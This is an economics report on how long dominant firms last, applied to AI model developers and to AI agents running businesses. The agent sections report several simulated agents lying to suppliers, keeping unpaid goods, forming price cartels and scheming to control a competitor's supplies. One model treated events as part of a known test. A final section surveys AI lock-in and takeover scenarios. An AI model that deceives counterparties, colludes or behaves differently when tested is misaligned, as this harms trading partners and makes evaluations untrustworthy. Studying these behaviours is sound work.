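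*Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kogan, Li and Papanikolaou, 2025) used the text of documents, rather than industry codes, to estimate how closely other companies' recent inventions resembled what a given firm does. Where the resemblance was strong, the firm's profits tended to grow more slowly over the next seven years. The gap widened each year and was largest for firms that innovated little themselves. A 2026 version uses firms' annual reports, so it also covers the majority of listed companies, which have no patents. It found that, within an industry, the effect was mainly to move profits between firms rather than change the total.

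In principle, this method could have picked up the threat to Kodak from chip makers. Its results also support part of Schumpeter's argument, since other firms' inventions hurt the firms they resemble. But it measures profits rather than market leadership, and a company whose profits grow more slowly for seven years may still be the largest in its market.

### How long can a leader expect to last?

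The displacement rates become easier to compare as expected tenures. If a firm has a chance q of losing its place within n years, and the risk is constant, its displacement rate is

m = −ln(1 − q) / n

and its expected tenure is 1/m. For a four-year chance of 10%, m is 2.6% a year and the tenure is 38 years.

| Position | Chance of losing it | Expected tenure | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
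| Top four, late 1990s | about 20% in four years | 18 years | 33% |
| Top four, latest estimate | about 10% in four years | 38 years | 59% |
| Largest firm, late 1990s | 15% in one year | 6 years | 4% |
| Largest firm, latest estimate | 9% in one year | 11 years | 15% |

The top-four rows use Bessen's figures, and the others use Olmstead-Rumsey's. The results differ so much partly because a firm that slips from first to second counts as displaced in Olmstead-Rumsey's data but not in Bessen's. Two close rivals could trade first place every few years for decades without either being in danger.

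None of the four rows describes a monopoly. The four largest American banks together had about 14% of their market in 1997 and about 20% in more recent data, so dropping out of the top four in such an industry is a much smaller fall than losing a 90% share. A firm with 90% probably has stronger barriers to entry protecting it than a typical leader does, and should last longer, but its larger profits also attract challengers. No study here examines such firms separately from ordinary leaders, and Olmstead-Rumsey's data end in 2017, before chatbots could have affected them.

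The averages also don't show how much leaders differ. Suppose half of new leaders face a displacement rate of 20% a year and last five years on average, while the other half face a rate of 2% and last 50. The average new leader lasts 27.5 years. The durable leaders stay ten times as long, so at any moment they hold ten of every eleven leading positions. The leaders in place at that moment would last another 46 years on average.

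In this example, half of all leaders fall quickly, and most of the famous stories are about them. The claim that dominance is "usually" temporary would be right about new leaders but badly wrong about most of the firms that are dominant now. In the actual data, the claim holds for first place in an industry, which changes hands about every 11 years on average. For a place among the top four, it holds only over a generation or so, since at the latest rate most of today's leaders would still be there in 20 years.

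## Do leaders in the AI industry keep their lead?

The largest firm in an American industry now keeps first place for about 11 years on average, while the best AI models of recent years have typically kept theirs for about seven weeks. These short leads are weak evidence that dominance in AI ends unusually fast, because a company whose model loses the lead can regain it with its next one, and chip suppliers have far fewer rivals than AI developers do.

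### Models and the companies behind them

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, and was the first of 17 models to hold the top score between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

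The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, but these were changes between models, and the lead passed between companies less often. Epoch AI's table of the record-setting models lists OpenAI as the developer of 12 of the 17, Anthropic of three and Google of two. In eight cases OpenAI passed its own previous model.

| Company with the leading model | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
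|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | not included |

OpenAI therefore had the best model on about 86% of the days between GPT-4's release and June 2026. Even the last change of leader is doubtful. Epoch recalculates its scores as it adds tests, and its two tables disagree. One puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the lead, and the other puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of it. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, though some of the differences are smaller than the margin of error.

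The same companies were still competing for first place in late 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 164, although Fable was ahead on programming tests. By November two newer models from the same companies, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the top scores, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

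Other tests can put a different company first. In a rival index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on 27 October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon next. Google then took the lead with Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic regained it in November with Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google led each of these rankings, though a buyer who wants the best model for one kind of work may reasonably ignore them all.

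### How close outsiders have come

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all building language models before GPT-4 came out. No company that started later has led Epoch AI's index, though several others have come close. The table compares some of their best models with the leading model at the time, using Epoch's scores.

| Company | Model | Released | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
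| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 0.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 150.2 | 12.3 |

The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Moonshot was four or five months behind and Thinking Machines more than ten. Meta and xAI each came within the margin of error of the highest score, but neither took the lead. Both later fell behind, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by almost 12 points in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4.5 by almost 9 points in July 2026. Catching up once does not seem to make it much easier to stay level.

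All the leaders have also been American. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI.

The companies closest behind the leaders often publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough computers can run the models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch's October 2025 study had found a lag of three months. A four-month lag leaves the leader little time to charge high prices for any particular ability, but the open models have not caught up.

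Open-weight models may lag further behind closed ones than older tests suggested. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, it based 60% of the score on tests whose questions or answers are not public, and the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. Some developers may have trained their models on material close to the public tests, which would have inflated their scores, or the new tests may cover work that closed models do better. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

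### Chips, equipment and cloud computing

AI developers need chips, and most of them rent computing power from cloud companies, which run large data centres. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these markets using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

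| Market | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processor | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The three largest cloud companies together hold 63% of their market. Three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory, Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines. Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, but does not calculate an index for them. That share alone would contribute 7,396 to the index.

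Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on models, the least concentrated part of the industry. But the figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through a single connection. On 20 July 2026, no company had more than 19% of OpenRouter's traffic. Its users have chosen to keep their options open, so they probably switch between companies more than the average customer does. The data does not include companies' direct contracts with OpenAI or people's use of ChatGPT on their phones.

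Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic that month, although no Chinese model has ever led Epoch's index. Many of these customers evidently preferred something other than the highest score, most likely a lower price. A developer can therefore lead in capability without dominating sales.

Akimitsu's figures also don't show how long the leading suppliers will last, since a market can have a single seller this year and a different one in ten years. But a challenger to ASML would first have to match its machines, whereas a challenger to OpenAI can rent computing power and buy the same chips. The personal computer industry developed in a similar way, with many interchangeable computer makers depending on Microsoft and Intel.

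Akimitsu argues that a supplier's power over price depends on its input's share of the product's cost. If gallium, a metal used in chips, makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds only 0.1% to that cost, and the main danger is that the supply stops. Accelerators are a much larger expense. If they made up half the cost of running a model, a 10% rise in their price would add 5%, which the developer would have to pay or pass on to its customers.

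He also notes that American antitrust law cannot reach most of the concentrated suppliers, because they are abroad or controlled by foreign governments. Governments have instead used export controls and industrial policy to contest these suppliers' dominance. If those fail, customers will have to wait for a new technology.

### Why one developer might win in the end

Competition among developers may also be temporary. Akimitsu cites Korinek and Vipra (2025), who find that economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and skilled staff push the market for large general-purpose models towards concentration. Economies of scale arise because a company pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Suppose two companies each spend $2 billion a year on training, and one has 100 million customers while the other has 20 million. Training costs the larger company $20 a customer and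 the smaller one $100. The larger company can charge less, or charge the same and spend more on its next model. Economies of scope arise because a company that sells its model to programmers can also sell it to lawyers without training another from scratch.

Data from users could have a stronger effect. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model an industry in which a better AI model attracts more users, whose feedback helps the company improve it further. They write the change in a company's capability as

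dK/dt = F(C, D) − δK

K is the company's stock of capability, C is its computing power and D is its useful data. F is the new capability it gets from combining the two, and δ is the rate at which its existing capability loses value. Zhang and Zhang assume that computing power and data are poor substitutes for each other, so a company short of data cannot fully make up for the shortage by buying more chips.

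Their model produces a single dominant company only if learning from user data is efficient enough, relative to how quickly the data goes out of date, for a small lead to grow. As a simplified example, suppose one company has 10 more units of user data than its rival. Its better AI model attracts extra users, who add 30% to this difference each year, while 20% of all data becomes useless. The difference then grows by 10% a year and reaches about 26 units after ten years. If the extra users added only 10%, the difference would shrink by 10% a year, to about 3.5 units after ten years.

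Above the threshold, the market tips towards one company even if no company cuts prices to ruin a rival or blocks newcomers. Zhang and Zhang tested their reasoning in a computer simulation, which cannot establish that real companies are above the threshold.

In March 2025, ChatGPT was receiving about eight times as many queries a day as Google's Gemini app, yet Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on Epoch's index that month. A large lead in chatbot users therefore did not guarantee the best model. This is only a rough test of whether usage data keeps a company ahead, because Google may have had useful data from search and its other products.

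### Why the lead may stay contested

Zhang and Zhang's model also includes a force that works against the leader. Customers care how an AI model compares with its rivals, so each improvement by a rival makes the leader's existing model less valuable. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A leader that stops improving its AI model can lose its advantage even though the model works as well as before.

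New techniques also spread. Competitors can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and copy some of its abilities without access to its weights. Zhang and Zhang mention distillation and the theft of weights as reasons a developer cannot keep its capability entirely to itself. The four-month lag of open-weight models is consistent with fast copying, but independent research could also produce it.

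Staff who change employers take what they know with them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a press report that Meta hired the specialist Ruoming Pang from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million. Such offers spread knowledge mainly to companies that can afford them, so they may keep three or four rich developers at a similar level without helping a start-up much.

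Customers can usually switch models easily too. A programmer who uses a service like OpenRouter may need to change little more than the model's name, and the new model is no less useful if other people use a different one. In this respect AI models resemble digital cameras more than social networks. Switching is harder for a business that has tested its procedures on one model or stored years of work in one company's software.

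Prices in November 2026 fit a market where customers can leave. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text by which developers charge) and $40 per million output tokens, less than it charged for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra, priced 20% below its predecessor, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported. Lower costs might explain part of these cuts, but a developer with no serious rival would have had less reason to pass the savings on.

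Low prices for AI models may strengthen the companies that make the chips. Zhang and Zhang argue that when AI gets cheaper, businesses build agents that reason for longer and use more tools, which raises total demand for computing power. If they are right, competition among model developers increases chip sales.

### What the record can show about AI agents

The record covers less than four years. Leaders in personal computers also changed often at first and then stopped changing, so frequent changes early in an industry do not show that its later leaders will be easy to displace. The pattern could also change if AI greatly speeds up its developers' own research. So far, among companies that sell AI, a particular model loses first place within weeks or months, but the few companies able to take first place have stayed the same.

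These rankings compare developers' products, so they do not yet show what would happen to an agent that owned assets. A developer that falls behind loses only its claim to have the best product, though its customers may then leave, as Kodak's did. Suppose that in 2023 an agent running on GPT-4 had earned enough to buy a warehouse and sign ten-year supply contracts. It would still have had both when Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in early 2024. A newer agent might have managed them better, but customers could not have transferred them to it by changing a subscription.

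No index measures what AI agents own. Agents are not legal persons, so a person or company would have to hold property for them, and ordinary company records would not show which decisions the agent had made. To calculate how often such agents are displaced, researchers would need records of their property and contracts over many years, including what happened to both when better models arrived.

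## Would an AI agent share the weaknesses that undid dominant firms?

An agent that owned a warehouse and ten-year supply contracts would keep them when a better model came out, but it could still manage them badly or miss the product that made them worthless. IBM's divisions quarrelled over a reputation they shared, Kodak owned factories that could make only film, and Seagate listened to customers who had no use for the next disk drive. Dominant firms have also learned slowly, changed course with each new chief executive, and hesitated to replace products that still made money. An AI agent might escape some of these weaknesses, because people can copy and retrain software.

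### Patel's case for automated firms

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, argued in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that AI agents would share the weaknesses that undid dominant firms. He imagined a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do basically anything a person can. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

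Patel's first point is that AI workers can be copied. Google has to find and train each good engineer, but it could run a thousand copies of an AI engineer for the price of the computing power. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace its 30,000 middle managers and apply the same aims to every product and negotiation. Patel expects this to remove the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue aims other than their employer's.

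The copies could also pool what they learned. A central AI would send out specialised copies and later absorb their knowledge through written summaries or direct changes to its own weights. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that corporations consist of people, who cannot be copied, so a firm cannot reproduce its culture and often cannot even preserve it. An AI firm could both preserve its culture and reproduce it.

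*The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the essay "important throughout" without examining its argument. Commenters on the essay were more critical. One objected that a firm that replaces its engineers also removes customers from the economy, which would hurt Google because it depends on other companies' advertising. This loss would hurt Google's rivals too, so it is not a reason to expect a leader to fall. Another, a hardware engineer with 30 years of programming experience, could not believe that computers would ever do non-trivial jobs well enough.

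### Why firms stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets can organise work. He answered that using a market is expensive, because a buyer has to find a seller, agree a price and write a contract. A firm avoids these costs but has to pay for management, and that cost rises as the firm takes on more. The firm stops growing when one more task would cost as much to manage as to buy from somebody else.

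Patel uses Coase's theory to predict that AI firms will be much larger than today's, because exact copies of an AI could communicate with almost no misunderstanding. But Coase compared the cost of managing work inside a firm with the cost of arranging it outside, and AI could lower both. Suppose a manufacturer keeps its own lorries because managing a delivery costs $10, while arranging one with an outside haulier would cost $12. If AI cuts the first cost to $4 and the second to $3, the manufacturer should sell the lorries, even though managing them costs less than before. Coase himself noted that inventions such as the telephone could change both costs. Agents that search, negotiate and draft contracts cheaply could therefore favour many small firms over one giant.

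Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's ideas, explained why management becomes more expensive as a firm grows. In a model he published in 1967, each layer of managers achieves only part of what the layer above wants. If each layer achieves 95%, an instruction keeps about 77% of its intended effect after five layers and about 60% after ten. If using copies of an AI agent as managers raised the figure to 99.9%, the instruction would keep 99% after ten layers, and a much larger firm could remain manageable.

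Williamson later asked why a large firm cannot match a group of small ones by leaving each unit alone and stepping in only where that helps. He answered that head office cannot credibly promise to stay out, so each unit's managers have less reason to run it well. Copies of an AI agent that do not work for a reward might not have this problem.

Patel does not think a single firm must take over the economy. A firm has to check its plans against some outside measure of success, which in a market is profit and loss. A firm that grows too large may lose that check. For example, an agent that owned every maker of a component would have no outside price to compare with its own costs, and might take years to discover that its factories were wasteful.

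### Agents that have run businesses

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claudius, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude model, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, such as stock records that always showed what each item had cost. The business spread to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer.

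Claudius still needed people to stack the shelves and catch its mistakes. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. It also offered a member of staff a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs then gave a Claude agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and handed Luna $100,000, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. The staff legally work for Andon Labs, not for the agent, according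 to Fortune (2026). A Stockholm café run by another agent seems to have done better, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but that report covers only its first two weeks.

Simulations allow fairer comparisons because every model can face the same market many times. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) had an agent run one vending machine. Each task was simple, but performance often got worse over long runs. Its successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Suppliers may cheat it or go out of business. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance at the end of the simulated year, $15,515. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

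*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which one agent ran 20 vending machines in factories, offices and other places for 180 simulated days, with a shared warehouse and a charge for every visit to a machine. The study based customer demand on a real vending company's sales records and compared five models with an ordinary program that ordered stock by standard formulas. The program finished with assets of 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000, but the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

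Simulations may also misrepresent how an agent would behave in a real market. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the published test. When a supplier failed or a customer complained, the model treated the event as part of a test. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and came 12th.

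None of these agents is close to dominance. The best simulated balance would pay about two months' rent on Andon Market. An agent might do better in a business that exists entirely online, where it needs no one to stock shelves, but these experiments did not test one. The experiments are useful mainly as early evidence on whether agents avoid the mistakes of human managers.

### Profits the agent already earns

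Arrow's replacement effect applies to any agent that maximises profit, because it does not depend on managers' attachment to an old product. Suppose an agent earns 10 a year from an existing product. A new product would earn 8 a year, take away 5 of the old profit, and cost the equivalent of 4 a year to develop. The agent would lose 1 a year by introducing it, while a newcomer, with no old profit to lose, would gain 4.

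A firm with quarrelling divisions might introduce the product anyway, because a division that does not sell the old one counts only the gain of 4. Copies of an AI agent that all put the whole business first would also count the loss on the old product and drop the idea. The unity that Patel expects could therefore make this weakness worse. Igami's study of disk drives is consistent with this, since its simulated incumbents adopted the new drive sooner when each was split into two independent companies.

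The agent's choice changes if it expects a newcomer to introduce the product, because it then loses 5 by waiting and only 1 by acting first. An agent that watched its possible competitors closely might act in time more often than a human firm would.

An AI agent could also spread its holdings over many industries. If it has 5% of the market for a product and invents a replacement that takes the whole market, its competitors account for 95% of the lost sales. An agent with 5% of each of 50 markets would have almost as much reason to innovate as a newcomer. But an agent that dominated one of those markets would have the usual monopolist's reason to protect it.

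### Copies in place of divisions

IBM's salespeople and PC managers fought partly over who got the credit for a sale. Copies of an AI agent that want only the best result for the business would have no reason to fight over credit. In Project Vend, however, shared aims did not produce good management. Anthropic gave Claudius, the agent running the shop, a manager called Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence".

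Anthropic concluded that Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. A manager is useful partly for noticing what staff have missed, and a copy may miss the same things. Another agent, Clothius, helped more by designing and ordering custom clothing, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

Copies with different jobs also hold different information. A copy that buys stock sees suppliers' prices and one that answers customers sees complaints, so they have to tell each other what matters. Even a single agent has trouble coordinating several sites. At six points in each AutoVend run, Shi and colleagues calculated how much an agent would gain by moving its existing product ranges to different machines. GPT-6.1 Sol fell 7% short of the best arrangement, while the ordinary program fell less than 3% short. GPT-6.1 Sol still finished with more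 money than the program, even though its choice of products also scored slightly lower. It kept its machines 89% full on average, against the program's 65%, and fuller machines attract more customers in the simulation.

Copying would not solve IBM's conflict over its reputation either, because customers would attach a reputation to an agent's name as they did to IBM's. Misconduct in one business could harm the others too. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a Vending-Bench 2 run in which Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier, claiming that its last distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. A real supplier who discovered this might warn everyone who dealt with the same agent. The agent could trade under separate names, but then a new business could not borrow the old one's good reputation the way IBM's PC did in 1981.

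Patel also expects the principal-agent problem to return in a worse form, because AI managers would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know no more than they do now. Kodak's shareholders resisted its digital plan in 2003 and demanded cash. Owners who could not judge an AI agent's plans might do the same.

### Customers, factories and skills

Loyalty to existing customers looks like the easiest of these weaknesses for an agent to escape, because an agent could cheaply set up the small separate units that Christensen recommended for new kinds of customer. A simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 cost $104 in computing fees with GPT-6 Sol, so a copy of the agent could look after a group of customers too small to justify a human manager.

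The agents tested so far have been too eager to please the people they dealt with. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made its agent Claudius act more like a friend who wants to be nice than like a trader. A developer could probably train this out.

Gaps in an agent's own records may be harder to correct. In AutoVend, agents could see what they sold but not what customers would have bought if the machines had stocked it. In one run, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about five weeks, although some had not sold in that time. It already had 2,158 units of one product in the warehouse when it ordered 80 more. Seagate's managers at least heard their customers' reasons, but they too had little information about buyers they did not serve.

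Retraining could do more to protect an agent from Kodak's skills problem. Kodak could not easily turn experts in coating film into chip designers, but an AI firm could run copies of a model that already knew how to design chips. Patel argues that data and intellectual property would then become the scarce assets. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or run AIs with the same skills, and still lack the millions of hours of driving records used to train Tesla's self-driving software. An agent that had spent ten years in film would likewise enter the chip industry without the chipmakers' data. If it rented its model, it would also depend on the developer to retrain that model.

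Retraining an AI agent would not reduce the fixed costs of its buildings. Andon Market's lease commits Andon Labs to $270,000 over three years, 2.7 times the budget of its agent Luna, and the rent would be the same with a much better agent. Kodak's film plants kept most of their costs as sales fell, and an agent that owned them would have had the same bills. An agent could hold shares instead, which are easier to sell than a factory, but it would have to foresee a decline before other investors did, because the share price would fall as soon as they saw it coming.

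### New models in place of new chief executives

Kodak sold its drug business under one chief executive and invested heavily in home printers under another. An agent does not retire, so it could in principle follow one plan for decades. It would still have to replace its underlying model from time to time. The best Vending-Bench 2 score among Western models has risen by about $822 a month, so an agent that kept its original model would soon run a business worse than its competitors.

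Replacing an agent's model can change its conduct as much as replacing a chief executive changes a firm's. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version of the test, called Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. When each ran a machine alone, Opus 5.5 earned $9,235 and Opus 5 earned $11,182. OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra in a lie, but found that the cheaper GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for.

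An agent can leave notes for the next model, as a retiring manager leaves files, but they help only if the agent uses them. By August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager, had dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that somebody first had to remind Luna of a policy it had written itself.

Never retiring also has a drawback. IBM recovered after it brought in Lou Gerstner from outside as chief executive. If an agent with a mistaken plan had no successor, its owners would have to notice the mistake and replace the agent themselves.

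### Learning and timing

Patel's central AI would learn from the experience of all its copies at once, but present agents do not reliably learn even from their own experience. Shi and colleagues compared days 16–45 of each AutoVend run with days 136–165 and found that assets grew more slowly in the later period in 13 of 15 runs. On day 163 of one run, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai tried to take more units of a product from the warehouse than it held, and corrected the order when the system rejected it. Five days later it made the same four requests and the same correction. Shi and colleagues note that stock levels and outside conditions also changed during the runs, so they cannot attribute the slowdown to poor learning alone.

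Models do improve a great deal between versions. Grok 4.3 finished a year in Vending-Bench 2 with $35, and Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537. But the developer, xAI, made those improvements, and any customer can buy the result, so they do not give one agent a lead over another that uses the same model.

Faster learning also might not have solved Kodak's timing problem, since its managers foresaw digital photography but expected it too early. More copies of an agent would not help if they all reasoned identically from the same evidence. If five firms each have an independent 30% chance of backing the right technology, the chance that at least one does is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). Five such copies would all back the same technology, so their chance would still be 30%.

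An agent could tell its copies to back different technologies. Patel suggests something similar, in which a firm gives more money and computing power to the departments that perform best. But if the agent backed five technologies and one succeeded, it would have to pay for the four failures too, which other firms' investors would pay for in an ordinary market.

### Rivals with the same agents

Much of Patel's essay compares AI firms with human ones. An agent that learns faster than people and never retires may well beat firms run by people, but its competitors could use agents too. Its position would then depend on how it compared with those agents.

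In September 2026 Andon Labs ran GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 separately and then against one another in four Arena games.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but it finished with 27% less than it earned alone and held only about 40% of the three agents' combined balance. Four games are too few to rank the agents reliably, and the simulated year ends before a leader could use its profits to expand.

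Rival agents do not always compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that in an earlier Arena test, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes another test, in which Claude Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier to control that competitor's supplies. Price-fixing is illegal, so the agent in this report's example could not rely on it. Supplying a competitor is usually lawful, and a competitor that depended on the leader for its stock would find the leader much harder to displace.

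Competitors may also be unable to get an equally good agent. The best Chinese models trail Western ones on Vending-Bench 2 by about 111 days, though their scores have been rising faster. A developer can also keep a model from most customers. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI lets only approved security customers use GPT-6 Cyber. But the model with the best general score is not necessarily the best at business. Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index in the same month it came 12th on Vending-Bench 2.

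If the leader and a newcomer run the same model, both benefit equally from an agent that learns fast, is cheap to copy and never retires. They differ in what they own. The leader has more money, data and contracts, but it also has ageing buildings, a reputation that may not suit the next product, and existing profits to protect. In the earlier example, the newcomer would still gain 4 from the new product and the leader would lose 1 by introducing it, however capable their shared model.

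## Could an AI agent turn a temporary lead into a lasting one?

An agent that lost its markets to a newcomer could still keep the money it had made in them. Kodak's film business collapsed, but the shareholders who had collected its dividends for decades kept them. An agent could invest its profits in its next business, in land, or in shares in the newcomer, so its wealth could grow each year even if it lost every market it had led.

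Human fortunes tend to shrink because people spend them, give them away and divide them among their heirs. An agent has no heirs and needs little for itself. If it started with $1 billion, earned 5% a year after inflation and reinvested everything, it would have about $131 billion after 100 years. A family that started with the same sum and earned the same return, but spent three-fifths of its income, would have about $7 billion.

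### How power could become permanent

Returns of 5% would keep an agent rich without giving it control over anyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. He thought that whether the leading project gained one would depend on how far ahead of its rivals it was and how quickly AI went from human level to far beyond it.

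In one of his examples, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and another three months to reach a level far above any human. When the leader finished, a rival six months behind would still be three months away from the point where its own AI did most of the work. Six months is an ordinary gap between competitors, and it would matter this much only because progress was so fast.

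*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how long such power could last. The aims of human institutions change as members die and successors reinterpret the rules. AI systems could store their goals exactly, compare copies and correct errors, so an institution run by them might pursue the same aims for millions of years. But the paper assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and defend that institution. It leaves open how a company or an agent would gain such support.

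William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Legislatures and courts would then have to settle in months questions that once took them decades. Also in 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought thought one country could outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anyone if growth sped up as an economy got larger, because its lead would then widen by itself.

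Suppose two holders of a resource start with 100 and 90 units. If both grow by 10% a year, the larger will always have 11% more. Now suppose each one's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the larger starts at 10% a year and the smaller at 9%, and both speed up as they grow. After nine years the larger has 1,000 units and the smaller about 474. The larger's lead has grown from 11% to 111%, though neither has broken a law or harmed the other.

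In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any single leap in AI capability or any dominant agent. Governments and companies listen to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. On this account, one agent could displace another every few years without people regaining any influence.

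*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That is a large assumption, because a society that became badly governed, or whose customers had no income, might stop paying for better AI.
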